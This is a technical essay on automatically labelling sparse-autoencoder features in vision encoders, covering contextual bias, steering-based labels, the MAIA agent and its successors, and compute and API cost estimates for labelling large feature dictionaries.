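|---|---|---|---|
| Misses direction | Wrong | Names direction | The labeller can't see it |
| Misses direction | Right | Names direction | The labeller sees it but doesn't mention it |
| Misses direction | Right | Misses direction | The grid doesn't make it obvious enough |

Addressing the first cause requires a different labeller, while addressing the second requires a different prompt, perhaps one that lists orientation among the things to consider.

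The number of images affects what a reasonable labeller should answer. Five dogs all face the same way by chance about 6% of the time, so among 1,000 features with five dog photographs each, roughly 60 would look like direction features by accident. A cautious labeller might therefore be right to leave direction out. With nine dogs per feature, only about 4 in 1,000 would look like direction features by accident.

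BlindTest's drawings would be convenient for testing geometric properties. Its pictures of overlapping circles vary in the number of circles, their size, the line width, the colours and the resolution, and 48 of them contain exactly seven circles. Nine of these, chosen to vary in everything else, would make a grid where the only shared property is having seven circles. Success on clean drawings might not carry over to photographs, so it would be better to use both.

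Some published checks come close to this design. Hoang and colleagues knew the correct classes of their ResNet50 neurons, but they took the images from the neurons' own rankings, so other properties could vary along with the class. GPT-4V probably saw the images correctly when it labelled the tench neuron "people holding fish".

*Letting the neural code speak* used V1 for a similar purpose, because neuroscientists have known for decades that its neurons respond to edges at particular angles and to particular spatial frequencies. The descriptions mentioned these properties even though the researchers had not supplied any knowledge of V1. This is a real success for the method, but only for V1 as a whole. The researchers searched for the best rotation, size and position of each generated image before measuring how strongly it activated a neuron, so a description that gave the wrong angle could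 still pass. Stripes drawn at a known angle and spacing would test whether the labeller can get those details right.

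## Background features mislabelled as foreground objects

Suppose a feature activates on branches, and all five of its top-activating images show a bird on a branch. Even a labeller that recognises both would have to guess which one activates the feature. If the prompt asks what the images have in common, the labeller will probably mention the bird first, as most people would.

Ferrando and colleagues call this error contextual bias. In one of their examples, the labeller assigned "Bird perched on a branch amidst blossoms" to a feature that seems to respond to the branches. The label describes the images accurately, so a better vision encoder wouldn't change it.

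The error starts in the image collection, because people usually photograph a branch when something is sitting on it. If 90% of the images that strongly activate a branch feature include a bird, there is a 59% chance that the top five all do. With 20 images the chance falls to 12%, so showing the model more images helps if the collection has some branches without birds. Enlarging the collection helps less, because most of the new branches will have birds on them too. That may be one reason Ferrando and colleagues' labels improved little once the collection exceeded about 15,000 images.

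### Why a wrong label can score well

Tests with generated images can miss this error because an image generator has learned from similar photographs and can reproduce the same backgrounds. Suppose it draws eight pictures for the label "bird", six with the bird on a branch and two with it in flight. A feature that detects branches is active on the six and inactive on the other two and on all the control photographs. If ties count as half a win, the AUROC is 0.875, so the label "bird" seems accurate even though the feature detects branches.

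CLIP similarity has the same weakness. *Concept Regions Matter* (2025) averaged CLIP's predictions over images that shared a type of background. Railway tracks strongly shifted the predictions towards "locomotive" and "bullet train", even when the main object was unrelated. CLIP would therefore probably give "train" a high score for a feature that is active only on the tracks, even if a mask hid every train.

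Intersection over union (IoU) is better at detecting this error. If a feature that responds to branches is labelled "bird", a segmentation model given that label outlines the bird, but the feature is active on the branch, so the two regions barely overlap.

### Labels from a blank picture

Ferrando and colleagues, whose study appeared at the computer vision conference CVPR in 2026, avoid the misleading photographs by steering. They give the vision encoder a plain white picture, and at one layer they change the activation vector $h_j$ at every patch $j$:

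$$h_j \leftarrow h_j + \alpha\, w_i$$

Here $w_i$ is the direction of feature $i$ in the SAE's dictionary, and $\alpha$ sets the strength of the change. They chose $\alpha$ using 500 set-aside features. The remaining layers of the encoder and the language model then run as usual, and the language model produces a description. Black pictures and random noise gave similar results to white pictures.

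Steering the feature with the birds produced the label "Dense cluster of thin, intertwining branches with small, dark berries". Steering another feature produced "Blurred, out-of-focus background creating a sense of depth and indistinctness". That feature would be hard to label from photographs, since a blurred background usually has something sharp in front of it. Earlier research had reported that depth and perspective features were unique to DINOv2. Ferrando and colleagues found apparent examples of both in Gemma 3's encoder, though they call this evidence anecdotal.

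Steering can also mislabel a feature, because the label describes how the feature's direction affects the later layers and the language model. That effect may not match what activates the feature. For example, if the later layers strongly associate branches with birds, steering a branch feature could still produce the word "bird".

The researchers also combined the two methods by adding the feature's direction while the encoder processed the five top-activating images. For the bird example, this gave the label "Flowering tree branch".

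### How the three methods compare

The study used SAEs with 8,192 features on two encoders. Gemma 3's encoder stayed frozen while Google trained the language model, whereas InternVL3-14B's encoder was trained jointly with its language model. The researchers labelled features from the middle layer of each encoder and from a layer three quarters of the way through Gemma's. Steering uses no photographs, so it has one score, while the other methods have separate scores for masks and heatmaps.

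| Encoder and layer | Score | Steering | Top images, masks | Top images, heatmaps | Combined, masks | Combined, heatmaps |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3, middle | AUROC | 0.675 | 0.723 | 0.791 | 0.788 | 0.838 |
| Gemma 3, middle | IoU | 0.211 | 0.211 | 0.198 | 0.216 | 0.203 |
| Gemma 3, later | AUROC | 0.773 | 0.782 | 0.857 | 0.810 | 0.908 |
| Gemma 3, later | IoU | 0.204 | 0.194 | 0.186 | 0.196 | 0.183 |
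| InternVL3-14B, middle | AUROC | 0.655 | 0.768 | 0.775 | 0.823 | 0.833 |
| InternVL3-14B, middle | IoU | 0.220 | 0.224 | 0.201 | 0.228 | 0.203 |

In every case, the combined method has the highest AUROC and steering alone has the lowest, so steering alone is a poor replacement for top-activating images. On Gemma's later layer, however, steering alone has a higher IoU than either combined version, so Ferrando and colleagues slightly overstate their result when they say the combined method is best on all their scores across models and layers.

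Heatmaps give a higher AUROC than masks in every comparison, and masks give a higher IoU. Contextual bias could explain this pattern. A heatmap leaves the bird visible, so the labeller is more likely to write "bird on a branch". The image generator then draws a branch, which activates the feature, while the segmentation model may outline the bird and miss the active region. Other explanations are possible, such as heatmaps making fragments easier to recognise, and the study doesn't separate them.

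The controls on 1,000 Gemma features are convincing evidence that steering labels depend on the feature. The AUROC was 0.691 with the correct direction, but below 0.45 with a random direction or another feature's direction. The combined method reached 0.806 on the same features, but it had no equivalent control. Combining the top-activating images with a random steering direction would show whether its advantage comes from the feature's own direction.

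Steering may be most useful as a check on labels from top-activating images. The closer in meaning a feature's steering label was to its top-image label, the better the top-image label scored, except on the CLIP score for Gemma. If one label is "bird" and the other is "branches", the feature is worth examining further.

For many features, none of the three methods produced a good label. The researchers chose the best of the three labels for each Gemma feature by ranking them on every score. They discarded any feature whose chosen label had an IoU below 0.2 or a mean activation on generated images below 0.3, which left about 5,000 of the 7,690 live features. The combined method supplied the most labels, and the other two supplied similar numbers.

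### How common the error is

To measure contextual bias, Ferrando and colleagues took the 300 features with the largest difference in IoU between steering labels and top-image labels. Gemma 3 27B sorted every label into "background", "animal" or "other". The table shows how many features have a steering label in "background" but a label from another method in "animal".

| Encoder | Marking | Top images | Combined |
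|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 | Masks | 23 (7.7%) | 12 (4.0%) |
| Gemma 3 | Heatmaps | 125 (printed as 47.7%) | 116 (38.6%) |
| InternVL3-14B | Masks | 19 (6.3%) | 13 (4.3%) |
| InternVL3-14B | Heatmaps | 125 (41.7%) | 117 (39.0%) |

One of the printed figures must be wrong, because 125 out of 300 is 41.7%, and 47.7% would be 143. The mistake matters because the paper cites the fall from 47.7% to 38.6% as evidence that the combined method reduces the bias. If the count of 125 is right, the combined method corrected a net of only nine labels, about the same as the eight it corrected for InternVL3-14B.

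These percentages don't estimate how often labels are wrong in general, because the researchers picked the features on which the methods disagreed most. A label for a branch and a label for a bird outline different parts of the picture, so this choice favours the error they wanted to study. If all 125 Gemma labels are wrong, they account for 1.6% of the live features. The other 7,390 may include more errors of the same kind, but the study didn't count them.

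The count also depends on the steering label being correct. The researchers inspected the features and found that steering often described the background accurately, but in some cases the feature may have responded to the animal. Steering's score of zero doesn't show that its labels are accurate, because a label sorted as "background" can't also be sorted as "animal".

The sorting also adds some uncertainty. The label "Bird perched on a branch amidst blossoms" mentions both the bird and the branch but can go into only one category, so some labels counted as errors may have named the right thing along with the wrong one.

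The difference between masks and heatmaps is much harder to dismiss, since heatmaps led to more than five times as many of these animal labels with both encoders. This makes sense because masking the inactive patches hides most of the bird. The vision-language model may still recognise the bird from the shape of the gap among the branches, which could explain some of the animal labels that remain with masks.

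A better estimate of the error rate would start with a random sample of features. People could look at the heatmaps and judge whether each label names something in the active region, something outside it, or both. They would need to see the unmarked images as well, since a heatmap can make a small object hard to recognise.

### Active regions can mislead too

A person who reads the heatmap correctly might still choose the wrong label. Han, Kim and Kwak (2025) point out in *Causal Interpretation of Sparse Autoencoder Features in Vision* that a transformer's attention layers mix information from the whole image, so a feature can be active at one patch because of something in another. For example, a feature might be active on a branch only because there is a bird nearby.

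One method traces each activation back to the parts of the input image that produced it. In CLIP, the resulting maps often differed from the ordinary activation maps. One feature appeared to respond to an open mouth, but its activation also depended on eyes and a nose, so "roaring face" was a better label. Inserting patches chosen by this method into images changed the feature's activation more effectively than inserting the patches with the highest activations.

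A mask that shows only the open mouth removes the eyes and nose, so the labeller has no evidence that the feature depends on them. Masks make the labeller less likely to name a bird that has no effect on the feature, but they also increase the risk that it omits one that does.

Three pictures are enough to separate the possibilities in the branch example:

| Picture | Feature for branches | Feature for birds | Feature for branches with a bird on them |
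|---|---|---|---|
| Bird on a branch | Active | Active | Active |
| Branch with no bird | Active | Inactive | Inactive |
| Bird in flight | Inactive | Active | Inactive |

The top-activating images supply only the first row. Filling the other two requires searching for contrast images, editing the feature inside the subject model, or making new images.

### MAIA, a labeller that runs experiments

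Rott Shaham, Schwettmann and colleagues (2024), in *A Multimodal Automated Interpretability Agent*, gave the labeller the means to make such pictures itself. Their system, MAIA, uses GPT-4V to write short Python programs that test a unit. A program can do the following:

- Fetch the 15 ImageNet images that activate the unit most, with the active regions marked.
- Generate new pictures from text with Stable Diffusion 1.5.
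- Edit a picture according to a written instruction.
- Measure the unit's activation on any of these pictures.
- Ask a separate copy of GPT-4V, which knows nothing of the earlier experiments, to describe the pictures.

MAIA usually starts from the top-activating images, forms a hypothesis about what the unit responds to, and tests it. For example, for a unit that seemed to respond to bow ties, it generated one image of a pet wearing a bow tie and another of a child wearing one. It continues testing until it outputs a description and a short label. For the branch feature, MAIA could generate one image of an empty branch and another of a flying bird, then compare the activations.

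The researchers used MAIA to label 100 units in each of three models: ResNet-152, DINO and a version of CLIP. They compared its labels with those from MILAN, a captioning model from 2022, and from human experts who used the same tools as MAIA on a quarter of the units. GPT-4 wrote prompts for pictures that should or should not activate each unit. On ResNet-152, the pictures that matched MAIA's labels had a mean activation of 3.50, compared with 2.99 for MILAN and 4.15 for the experts. MAIA also scored higher than MILAN on the other two models, where its results were close to the experts'.

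### Artificial neurons with known answers

Nobody knows the correct label for most real units, so Rott Shaham and colleagues also built 85 synthetic neurons. Each one consists of an object detector and a segmentation model that look for a concept chosen in advance. The synthetic neuron returns the detector's confidence as its activation and marks the region that contains the concept. There are three types:

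| Type | When it is active | Examples |
|---|---|---|
| Single concept | The concept is present | Stripes, feathers |
| Either of two concepts | At least one of them is present | A bird or a dog |
| Conditional | The first concept is present together with the second | A dog with a leash, the sky with a bird |

The conditional neuron for sky with a bird is a closely related case. It marks the sky, but only in pictures that also contain a bird. "Bird" and "sky" are both incomplete labels for it, but neither the top-activating images nor the marked regions would prove that they are incomplete.

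Human judges compared pairs of labels with the correct answer and chose the better match. They preferred MAIA's label to MILAN's in 73% of comparisons and to the experts' in 53%. They preferred the experts' label to MILAN's in 83%. The experts labelled only about 21 of the synthetic neurons, and ten people judged each comparison, so 53% is best read as a tie.

The results combine all three types, so they don't show how well MAIA handled the conditional neurons. The synthetic neurons are also simpler than many real ones. The researchers note that their detector can't imitate a neuron that responds to edges, or to a pattern such as the spokes shared by flowers and bicycle wheels.

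### What the experiments add

The researchers removed some of MAIA's tools to find out how much the experiments contribute. In one version, MAIA could look at top-activating ImageNet images but couldn't generate or edit images. The table gives the mean activation on images that should activate the unit, followed by the mean on images that should not.

| Subject model | ImageNet images only | Stable Diffusion 1.5 | DALL-E 3 |
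|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-152 | 3.53 / 1.54 | 3.56 / 1.33 | 4.64 / 1.53 |
| DINO | 1.48 / −0.37 | 1.98 / −0.23 | 1.88 / −0.27 |
| CLIP | 2.34 / 1.90 | 3.62 / 1.75 | 4.34 / 1.90 |

The benefit was greatest for CLIP. Labels written from ImageNet images alone separated the two sets of pictures by 0.44, while the labels in the Stable Diffusion column separated them by 1.87. On ResNet-152, the gain was much smaller, from 1.99 to 2.23. Switching to DALL-E 3, a better image generator, helped on ResNet-152 and CLIP but not on DINO.

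Each row covers only about 25 units, so small differences may be noise. The column headings also don't make clear whether the Stable Diffusion figures describe the full system or a version that used only generated pictures. The researchers report that, on average, the full system did better than either version with fewer tools.

Another of their tests is closer to the branch problem. They trained a small classifier on Spawrious, a set of generated pictures in which each of four dog breeds usually appears against its own type of background. The test pictures pair breeds and backgrounds differently, so a classifier that relies on the background makes mistakes. MAIA examined 50 informative neurons in the last layer and kept the 22 it classified as responding to a breed regardless of the background.

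| Neurons used | Accuracy on the test pictures |
|---|---|
| All 512 | 73.1% |
| The 50 most informative | 77.9% |
| 22 chosen at random from the 50 | 70.5% |
| 22 chosen by a standard statistical method | 75.7% |
| 22 chosen by MAIA | 83.7% |

The statistical method reached 86.5% when the researchers gave it pictures in which breeds and backgrounds were evenly mixed. MAIA's result is impressive because its dataset had no such pictures. But the researchers used the prompt to explain the difference between neurons that respond to a breed and neurons that respond to something misleading. An ordinary labelling prompt contains no such warning about which mistake to look for. The test pictures also came from an earlier version of Stable Diffusion, so MAIA's generator could probably imitate them unusually well.

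### Where MAIA goes wrong

MAIA relies on an image editor to alter pictures for its experiments. The editor often failed to remove objects, so the researchers told MAIA to request replacements instead. In the branch example, "replace the bird with a pine cone" would be a safer instruction than "remove the bird", because an edited picture that still contains the bird can support the wrong label. The editor also struggled with unusual changes, such as turning a person into a vase.

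MAIA also sometimes stopped testing too early. In one case, it generated an underwater picture that activated a unit more strongly than any ImageNet image had, then gave the unit a label specific to that picture without testing anything else. Rott Shaham and colleagues call this confirmation bias and say that people still need to supervise the system.

A later test by another group was less favourable. In *Rethinking Crowd-Sourced Evaluation of Neuron Explanations*, Oikarinen, Yan and colleagues (2025) used MAIA with the newer GPT-4o to label 100 neurons from each of two image classifiers. Crowdworkers marked which images contained the concept named in each label, and the researchers estimated how well these marks correlated with the neurons' activations across the whole ImageNet validation set.

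| Method | Mean correlation |
|---|---|
| Linear Explanations, limited to one concept | 0.195 |
| CLIP-Dissect | 0.160 |
| MAIA | 0.125 |
| INVERT | 0.122 |
| Bai and colleagues' method | 0.120 |

MAIA did no better than much simpler methods that choose a label from a fixed list. Oikarinen and colleagues suggest this is because MAIA focuses on strong activations, which can make its labels too specific, and because its quality varies a lot between neurons. On the first attempt, it produced no label for about 10 neurons in one classifier and 20 in the other. They think methods based on language models might do better on SAE features, which tend to have a single meaning, but they didn't test this.

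The test measures general accuracy, so MAIA might still be better than the other methods at separating objects from their backgrounds. Comparing the methods on features such as branches and railway tracks would test this more directly.

### Later agents

*Automated Detection of Visual Attribute Reliance with a Self-Reflective Agent* (2025) describes SAIA, a successor built on MAIA's tools. MAIA had to put all the code for an experiment into one function, whereas SAIA can write several blocks of code, reuse results from earlier experiments, and arrange pictures and text in whatever format it needs. It also works with newer models, particularly Claude 3.5 Sonnet. These changes make it easier to run a series of related tests, such as showing the same bird against several backgrounds.

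*Letting the neural code speak* extends the approach to neurons in monkeys. The researchers can't show a living animal millions of pictures, so they use a network that predicts the neurons' responses. Their conclusions depend on this network responding to generated pictures as the real neurons would.

Stammer and colleagues use the same kind of agent, but only on the features that a particular classifier needs, because they think running repeated experiments on every feature in a dictionary would take too many resources.

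They still recommend that a person check the names, partly because a correct label can reveal a problem with the classifier itself. If a classifier relies on a feature for branches to recognise birds, "branches" is the right label, but the classifier may fail on a bird standing on a beach.

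## The cost of labelling a whole dictionary

Stammer and colleagues worried about the cost of agents that run repeated experiments, but the cost of ordinary labelling also adds up when a dictionary has tens of thousands of features. Part of that cost comes from running the whole image collection through the subject model and the SAE once. The rest grows with the number of features.

### Compute for the pass and for each label

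Ferrando and colleagues estimate both parts in floating-point operations, the single additions and multiplications that a computer performs. They use a common rule of thumb, which is that a model needs about two operations per parameter for every token it processes. For the pass, this gives

$$C_{\text{pass}} \approx N \cdot T_{\text{img}} \cdot 2 \cdot (P_{\text{sub}} + P_{\text{SAE}})$$

$N$ is the number of images and $T_{\text{img}}$ the number of vectors per image, which is 4,096 for Gemma 3. $P_{\text{sub}}$ is the number of parameters in the subject model. $P_{\text{SAE}}$ is the number in the SAE's encoder, which equals the length of an activation vector times the number of features. Each label then costs

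$$C_{\text{label}} \approx 2\,(k\,T_{\text{img}} + T_{\text{prompt}} + T_{\text{expl}})\,P_{\text{sub}}$$

where $T_{\text{prompt}}$ is the length of the instruction in tokens and $T_{\text{expl}}$ is the maximum length of the label.

Both formulas use $P_{\text{sub}}$ and $T_{\text{img}}$, but the pass and the labelling use different parts of the model. The pass needs only the vision encoder, which has about 400 million parameters and processes 4,096 patches per image. The labeller has 27 billion parameters, but its language model processes only the 256 averaged tokens per image, so the second formula overstates its image input by a factor of 16.

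The next table compares the two ways of counting, assuming 50,000 images, five images per label, and 250 tokens for the instruction and label together.

| Step | 27 billion parameters and 4,096 tokens throughout | Encoder and language model counted separately |
|---|---|---|
| Pass over 50,000 images | 1.1 × 10¹⁹ | 1.7 × 10¹⁷ |
| One label | 1.1 × 10¹⁵ | 9.9 × 10¹³ |
| Labels for 7,690 live features | 8.6 × 10¹⁸ | 7.6 × 10¹⁷ |

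With shared values, the pass takes more computation than all the labels together. The correction to separate values reverses this, and the labels take about 4.5 times as much computation as the pass. Ferrando and colleagues write that the pass dominates when the image collection is large, which by the corrected count would mean more than about 227,000 images for this dictionary. Both counts leave out the computation that attention layers use to compare patches with one another. With 4,096 patches, this adds substantially to the pass, but the labels still take more.

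The reported running times also suggest that the pass takes little compute. Training the SAE for Gemma 3 took about six hours on one H100 graphics processor (GPU), including the time to run 1.28 million images through the encoder. At the same speed, 50,000 images would take about 14 minutes. Training the SAE for InternVL3 took three hours.

Steering needs no pass over the image dataset and only one blank picture per feature, so by the corrected count a steering label costs less than a third as much as an ordinary one. It is usually less accurate, though. The combined method costs about the same as ordinary labelling.

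### A priced example with 524,288 features

*A suite of Vision Sparse Autoencoders*, a 2024 release, contains eight SAEs for different layers of one CLIP model. Each has 65,536 features, so there are 524,288 features to label in total. The researchers trained each SAE on 1.2 billion vectors from 4.5 million images, and 32 features can be active at any one patch.

Labelling these features by hand is impractical. In *Scaling Automatic Neuron Description* (Choi, Huang and colleagues, 2024), an expert spent six hours describing 100 neurons of a language model, or 3.6 minutes each. At that pace, 524,288 features would take over 31,000 hours.

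The pass takes little compute here too. The CLIP encoder has about 300 million parameters, fewer than the 537 million in the encoders of the eight SAEs combined. Running a million images through all of them takes about 4.3 × 10¹⁷ operations, or a little over an hour on an A100, an older GPU, at a third of its peak speed. Storing the results would be harder, since a million images would produce about 66 billion non-zero activations. A program can instead keep a running list of the top 20 images for each feature, which takes only about 10 million entries.

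The price of the labels depends on how the provider counts image tokens. As of October 2026, OpenAI covers each image with squares of 32 × 32 pixels, multiplies the number of squares by 1.2 for its recent models, and rounds up. A 224 × 224 image needs 49 squares, or 59 tokens. A 3 × 3 grid of such images is 672 pixels wide and needs 441 squares, or 530 tokens.

For the images with heatmaps, I assume a composite like that of Dravid and colleagues, with 20 rows of three cells, each 224 pixels wide. This composite needs 2,940 squares, or 3,528 tokens. Every request also includes 200 tokens of instructions, and every answer is 50 tokens long.

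In late September 2026, OpenAI charged $10 per million input tokens and $50 per million output tokens for GPT-6 Astra, its most capable model. GPT-5.6 Sol cost $4 and $20, a promotional price that OpenAI guaranteed until November 21.

The example runs the open model Gemma 3 27B on rented A100s. Choi and colleagues' bill works out to $1.79 per GPU-hour in 2024, and I assume each GPU performs 100 trillion useful operations per second. Gemma 3 would squash the tall composite into a square, so it receives the 60 cells as separate pictures.

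| | Nine-image grid | Nine separate images | Twenty images with heatmaps |
|---|---|---|---|
| Input tokens per label, OpenAI | 730 | 731 | 3,728 |
| Input tokens in total, OpenAI | 383 million | 383 million | 1,955 million |
| Cost with GPT-6 Astra | $5,100 | $5,100 | $20,900 |
| Cost with GPT-5.6 Sol | $2,060 | $2,060 | $8,340 |
| Input tokens per label, Gemma 3 | 456 | 2,504 | 15,560 |
| Input tokens in total, Gemma 3 | 239 million | 1,313 million | 8,158 million |
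| Cost with Gemma 3 27B | $80 | $440 | $2,700 |

The output is 26 million tokens in every case. The Gemma 3 figures are the least certain because GPUs are less efficient when a model generates its answer token by token, so the true cost could easily be several times higher.

With OpenAI's models, a grid of nine images costs the same as sending the nine images separately at the same size. Hoang and colleagues tiled their images partly to save money, but tiling saves nothing when the price depends on the number of pixels. Gemma 3 uses 256 tokens for any picture, so sending the images separately costs more than five times as much as sending the grid.

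Image size can affect the cost more than the choice of model does. A 1,024 × 1,024 image takes 1,229 tokens, or about half a cent at $4 per million tokens, according to OpenAI's *Image input token and cost calculator*. Using nine images of this size per feature would raise the bill for GPT-6 Astra from $5,100 to about $60,000. The CLIP model in this example works with 224-pixel images, so the feature can't depend on the extra detail, although that detail might help the labeller recognise what the image shows.

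Automatic resizing can make a request cheaper than expected, but it loses detail. By default, GPT-5.4 shrinks any picture whose longer side exceeds 2,048 pixels. This would reduce the composite above from 3,528 tokens to 768 and make each cell about 102 pixels wide.

The table also leaves out the cost of reasoning, the text that a model writes for itself before it answers, which OpenAI bills as output. If GPT-6 Astra wrote 500 tokens of reasoning per label, the bill would rise by $13,100, and the nine-image grid would cost more than three times as much as in the table. A trial run on a few hundred features would estimate the cost much better than any calculation based on picture sizes.

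### Scoring can cost more than labelling

Testing every label with five pairs of held-out images, as in *From Activation to Intervention*, costs about $9,000 if GPT-6 Astra judges each pair in a separate request with two small images and about 200 tokens of text. Writing the labels from grids costs $5,100. Putting all five pairs into one request lowers the testing cost to $4,800, but the judge's answer on one pair may then influence its answer on the next.

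The simulation method of Chiaburu and colleagues also takes more computation to score a label than to write one. Gemma reads 80 captions to write a label and 160 to test it, and the test requires it to output 160 numbers instead of one sentence. LLaVA writes up to 100 tokens per caption, so the test captions for each feature can total 16,000 tokens. Captioning the squares takes another 240 LLaVA calls per feature if no two features share an image. A caption depends only on the image, so it makes sense to store and reuse each one.

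Generating images can be even more expensive. Hoang and colleagues' check uses 100 generated images per unit, so this release would need 52 million. At one second per image, that would take about 14,600 GPU-hours and cost $26,000 at the rate above, more than the most expensive labels in the table.

*Beyond Top Activations* (2026) calculates the cost of human raters per neuron as the number of images, times the number of raters per image, times the price of one rating. With 20 images, three raters and one cent per rating, each feature costs 60 cents and the whole release about $315,000. More demanding tasks cost more. In Chiaburu and colleagues' survey, participants needed 25 minutes on average to describe and simulate two features.

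A random sample of labels is enough to estimate a dictionary's average label quality. For 1,000 features, the five-pair test costs about $17 and the human ratings cost $600. The sample can't show which of the remaining labels are wrong, so a researcher who wants to rely on a particular label still has to test it.

Choi and colleagues scored every label, and kept the cost down by training a small model for the task. They worked on Llama 3.1 8B, an open language model, and labelled all 458,752 neurons in the layers they studied. Generating the labels cost $15,951 and scoring them cost $5,174, a total of about 4.6 cents per neuron.

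Most of that money went to generating extra candidate descriptions to choose from. They labelled each neuron's positive and negative activations separately, with 25 candidates for each sign. Generating one candidate per sign would have cost about $640, and scoring those candidates would have taken 116 GPU-hours instead of 2,891.

### Skipping features

The simplest way to save money is to skip dead features. If about 6% of the features were dead, as in Ferrando and colleagues' dictionary, this would cut the $5,100 bill by $315. Every live feature would still get a label as long as the image collection is varied enough to activate them all.

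Chiaburu and colleagues filter much more strictly. They divide each image into 16 squares and drop any feature that is active on 320 squares or fewer across the whole collection. They then rank the rest by mean activation and keep the top 200 of 12,288. This cuts the number of features to label by over 98%, but it also excludes rare ones. A feature that is active on half the squares in each of ten sundial photographs, and nowhere else, is active on only 80 squares, so it would never get a label. The scores cover only the 200 remaining features, which may be easier or harder to explain than the less active ones.

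Some researchers also skip features that are active almost everywhere, since their top-activating images may have little in common. The right cut-off depends on the SAE. In one type of SAE that Chiaburu and colleagues trained, an average of half the features were active on each patch, so skipping features active on more than 10% of patches would remove at least 44% of the dictionary. A feature that is active almost everywhere may still be important, for example if it represents brightness.

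Researchers can instead label only the features that a question requires. Stammer and colleagues' skin lesion classifier used 447 features, which would cost about $18 to label with GPT-6 Astra from 20 images with heatmaps. If a researcher can afford to label only one SAE from the 2024 release, the layer 20 SAE seems a reasonable choice, because a preliminary test in the release found its features the most likely to have a single meaning.

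Searching the dictionary for a concept requires a label for every feature. Ferrando and colleagues found their features for depth and perspective by comparing the meaning of a search phrase with that of every label. They could not have done this if they had labelled only the features they already considered interesting.

Researchers also pay for labels they later discard. Ferrando and colleagues' quality filter kept about 5,000 of 7,690 live features, so each label they kept cost about 1.5 times as much as each label they generated. Researchers can skip dead features in advance, but they usually can't identify a feature that is hard to explain until the labeller has tried to explain it.

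### Paying less for each request

Batch processing is the easiest discount to accept, because there is no reason to expect it to change the quality of the labels. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* page lists it at half the standard price, but answers are slower. At that price, the grid labels would cost $2,570 and the labels from 20 images would cost $10,400.

Caching gives a discount on text or images that several requests share. When requests begin with the same tokens, the provider can reuse its earlier work on them, and OpenAI charges $1 per million for these tokens instead of $10. For the first request, it charges $12.50 per million to store them. The shared material has to come first, so the instruction must precede the top-activating images.

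Caching a 200-token instruction would save little, and the instruction may be too short to qualify. Caching saves more when the prompt includes worked examples. Three example grids like those of Karmacharya and colleagues add 1,590 tokens to every request, which would cost $8,300 over the whole release without caching and about $830 with it.

Using fewer worked examples may be better. When Choi and colleagues varied the number of examples for text neurons, adding more made the descriptions worse. They suggest that extra examples reduce the variety among the candidate descriptions, but this doesn't explain why descriptions also got worse with only one candidate. Nobody seems to have repeated the test with images.

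Another way to share the instruction is to put several features into one request. With ten features per request, each label uses 180 fewer tokens, which saves about $940 on GPT-6 Astra. OpenAI accepts up to 1,500 images per request, so ten grids fit easily, but requests of more than 272,000 input tokens cost twice as much per input token.

If features are combined, the labeller could attach a label to the wrong grid or describe one feature with a word suggested by its neighbour. But comparing similar features might help it give them more specific labels. The saving is small, so I would test a few hundred features both ways before combining them.

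### Using a cheaper labeller

Switching to a cheaper model can save more than any of these discounts. GPT-6 Luna, the cheapest model in its family, costs $0.10 per million input tokens and $0.50 per million output tokens. If images use as many tokens with Luna as with GPT-6 Astra, labelling the whole release from grids could cost about $51. But a cheaper model may miss more of what the images have in common, and none of the labelling studies described here tested Luna.

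Some evidence from text suggests that open models can label features for less money. EleutherAI, an open-model research group, estimated that labelling 1.5 million GPT-2 features would cost $1,300 with Llama 3.1 and $8,500 with Claude 3.5 Sonnet, compared with about $200,000 for earlier methods. The better procedure therefore saved much more than the open model did.

For images, the evidence on small labellers is mixed. Small Gemma models nearly matched larger ones when Chiaburu and colleagues gave them captions, but not when Ferrando and colleagues used them for steering. A small model may be good enough at summarising descriptions but not at interpreting images.

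Distillation is a way to make a small labeller better at this one task. It means training a small model to imitate the best output of a larger or slower procedure. Choi and colleagues did it in stages:

1. GPT-4o-mini, a cheap OpenAI model, wrote 50 candidate descriptions for each of 2,000 neurons.
2. A simulator scored the candidates by how well they predicted the neuron's activations on held-out text.
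3. The researchers fine-tuned GPT-4o-mini on the best candidate for each neuron.
4. The fine-tuned model wrote 25 candidates for every neuron in Llama 3.1 8B, and the simulator chose the best.
5. The researchers fine-tuned Llama 3.1 8B itself on the chosen descriptions of 8,000 neurons.

The final model has only 8 billion parameters but scored higher than the fine-tuned GPT-4o-mini. Choi and colleagues still used GPT-4o-mini for their published labels, because they had too few GPUs to run the small model as quickly. The 4.6 cents per neuron is therefore the price of using GPT-4o-mini, not the 8-billion-parameter model.

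On 100 neurons, the published labels scored 0.61 on average, and the human expert's labels scored 0.55. The simulator had been trained on similar automatic labels, which could have biased it towards them. A larger Llama model without this training also gave the automatic labels higher scores, but by a smaller margin, 0.38 to 0.34.

This labeller reads text with the most activating words marked, so it can't label a vision feature. A version for images would need a small vision-language model and several thousand good labels to learn from. It would also learn the faults of the score used to select those labels. If the score favours labels that are too narrow, as a mean over generated images can, the small model will learn to write narrow labels. Fine-tuning the language model would do little to help it describe differences between images that the vision encoder doesn't represent.

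### A cheap label first, a better one where needed

A researcher can also combine two labellers. The cheap one labels every feature, a test finds the labels that work badly, and the expensive one tries those again with more images. In June 2026, OpenAI's *API Pricing* page listed GPT-5.4 mini at $0.75 per million input tokens and $4.50 per million output tokens. With that model for the first round, the whole release would cost roughly the following:

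| Step | Features | Cost |
|---|---|---|
| Label from a nine-image grid, GPT-5.4 mini | 524,288 | $405 |
| Test on five pairs in one request, GPT-5.4 mini | 524,288 | $370 |
| Label again from 20 images with heatmaps, GPT-6 Astra | 104,858 (the lowest-scoring fifth) | $4,170 |
| Total | | $4,945 |

This is less than a quarter of the $20,900 it would cost to use the more expensive method on every feature. Batch processing would lower this cost further, while reasoning would raise it.

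The plan depends on the test in the second step. Many low-scoring features may respond to a mix of things that no labeller could describe in one phrase, and most of the second round's money would then go to them. A prompt that allows several descriptions would help. Five pairs per feature is also a very small test, because a label no better than guessing would still score at least four out of five about 19% of the time. Many useless labels would therefore never reach the second round.

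A more serious problem is that the cheap model scores its own labels, so a wrong label can pass the test and never reach GPT-6 Astra. Sending a random sample of 1,000 high-scoring features to the second round as well would show how often this happens, at a cost of about $40.
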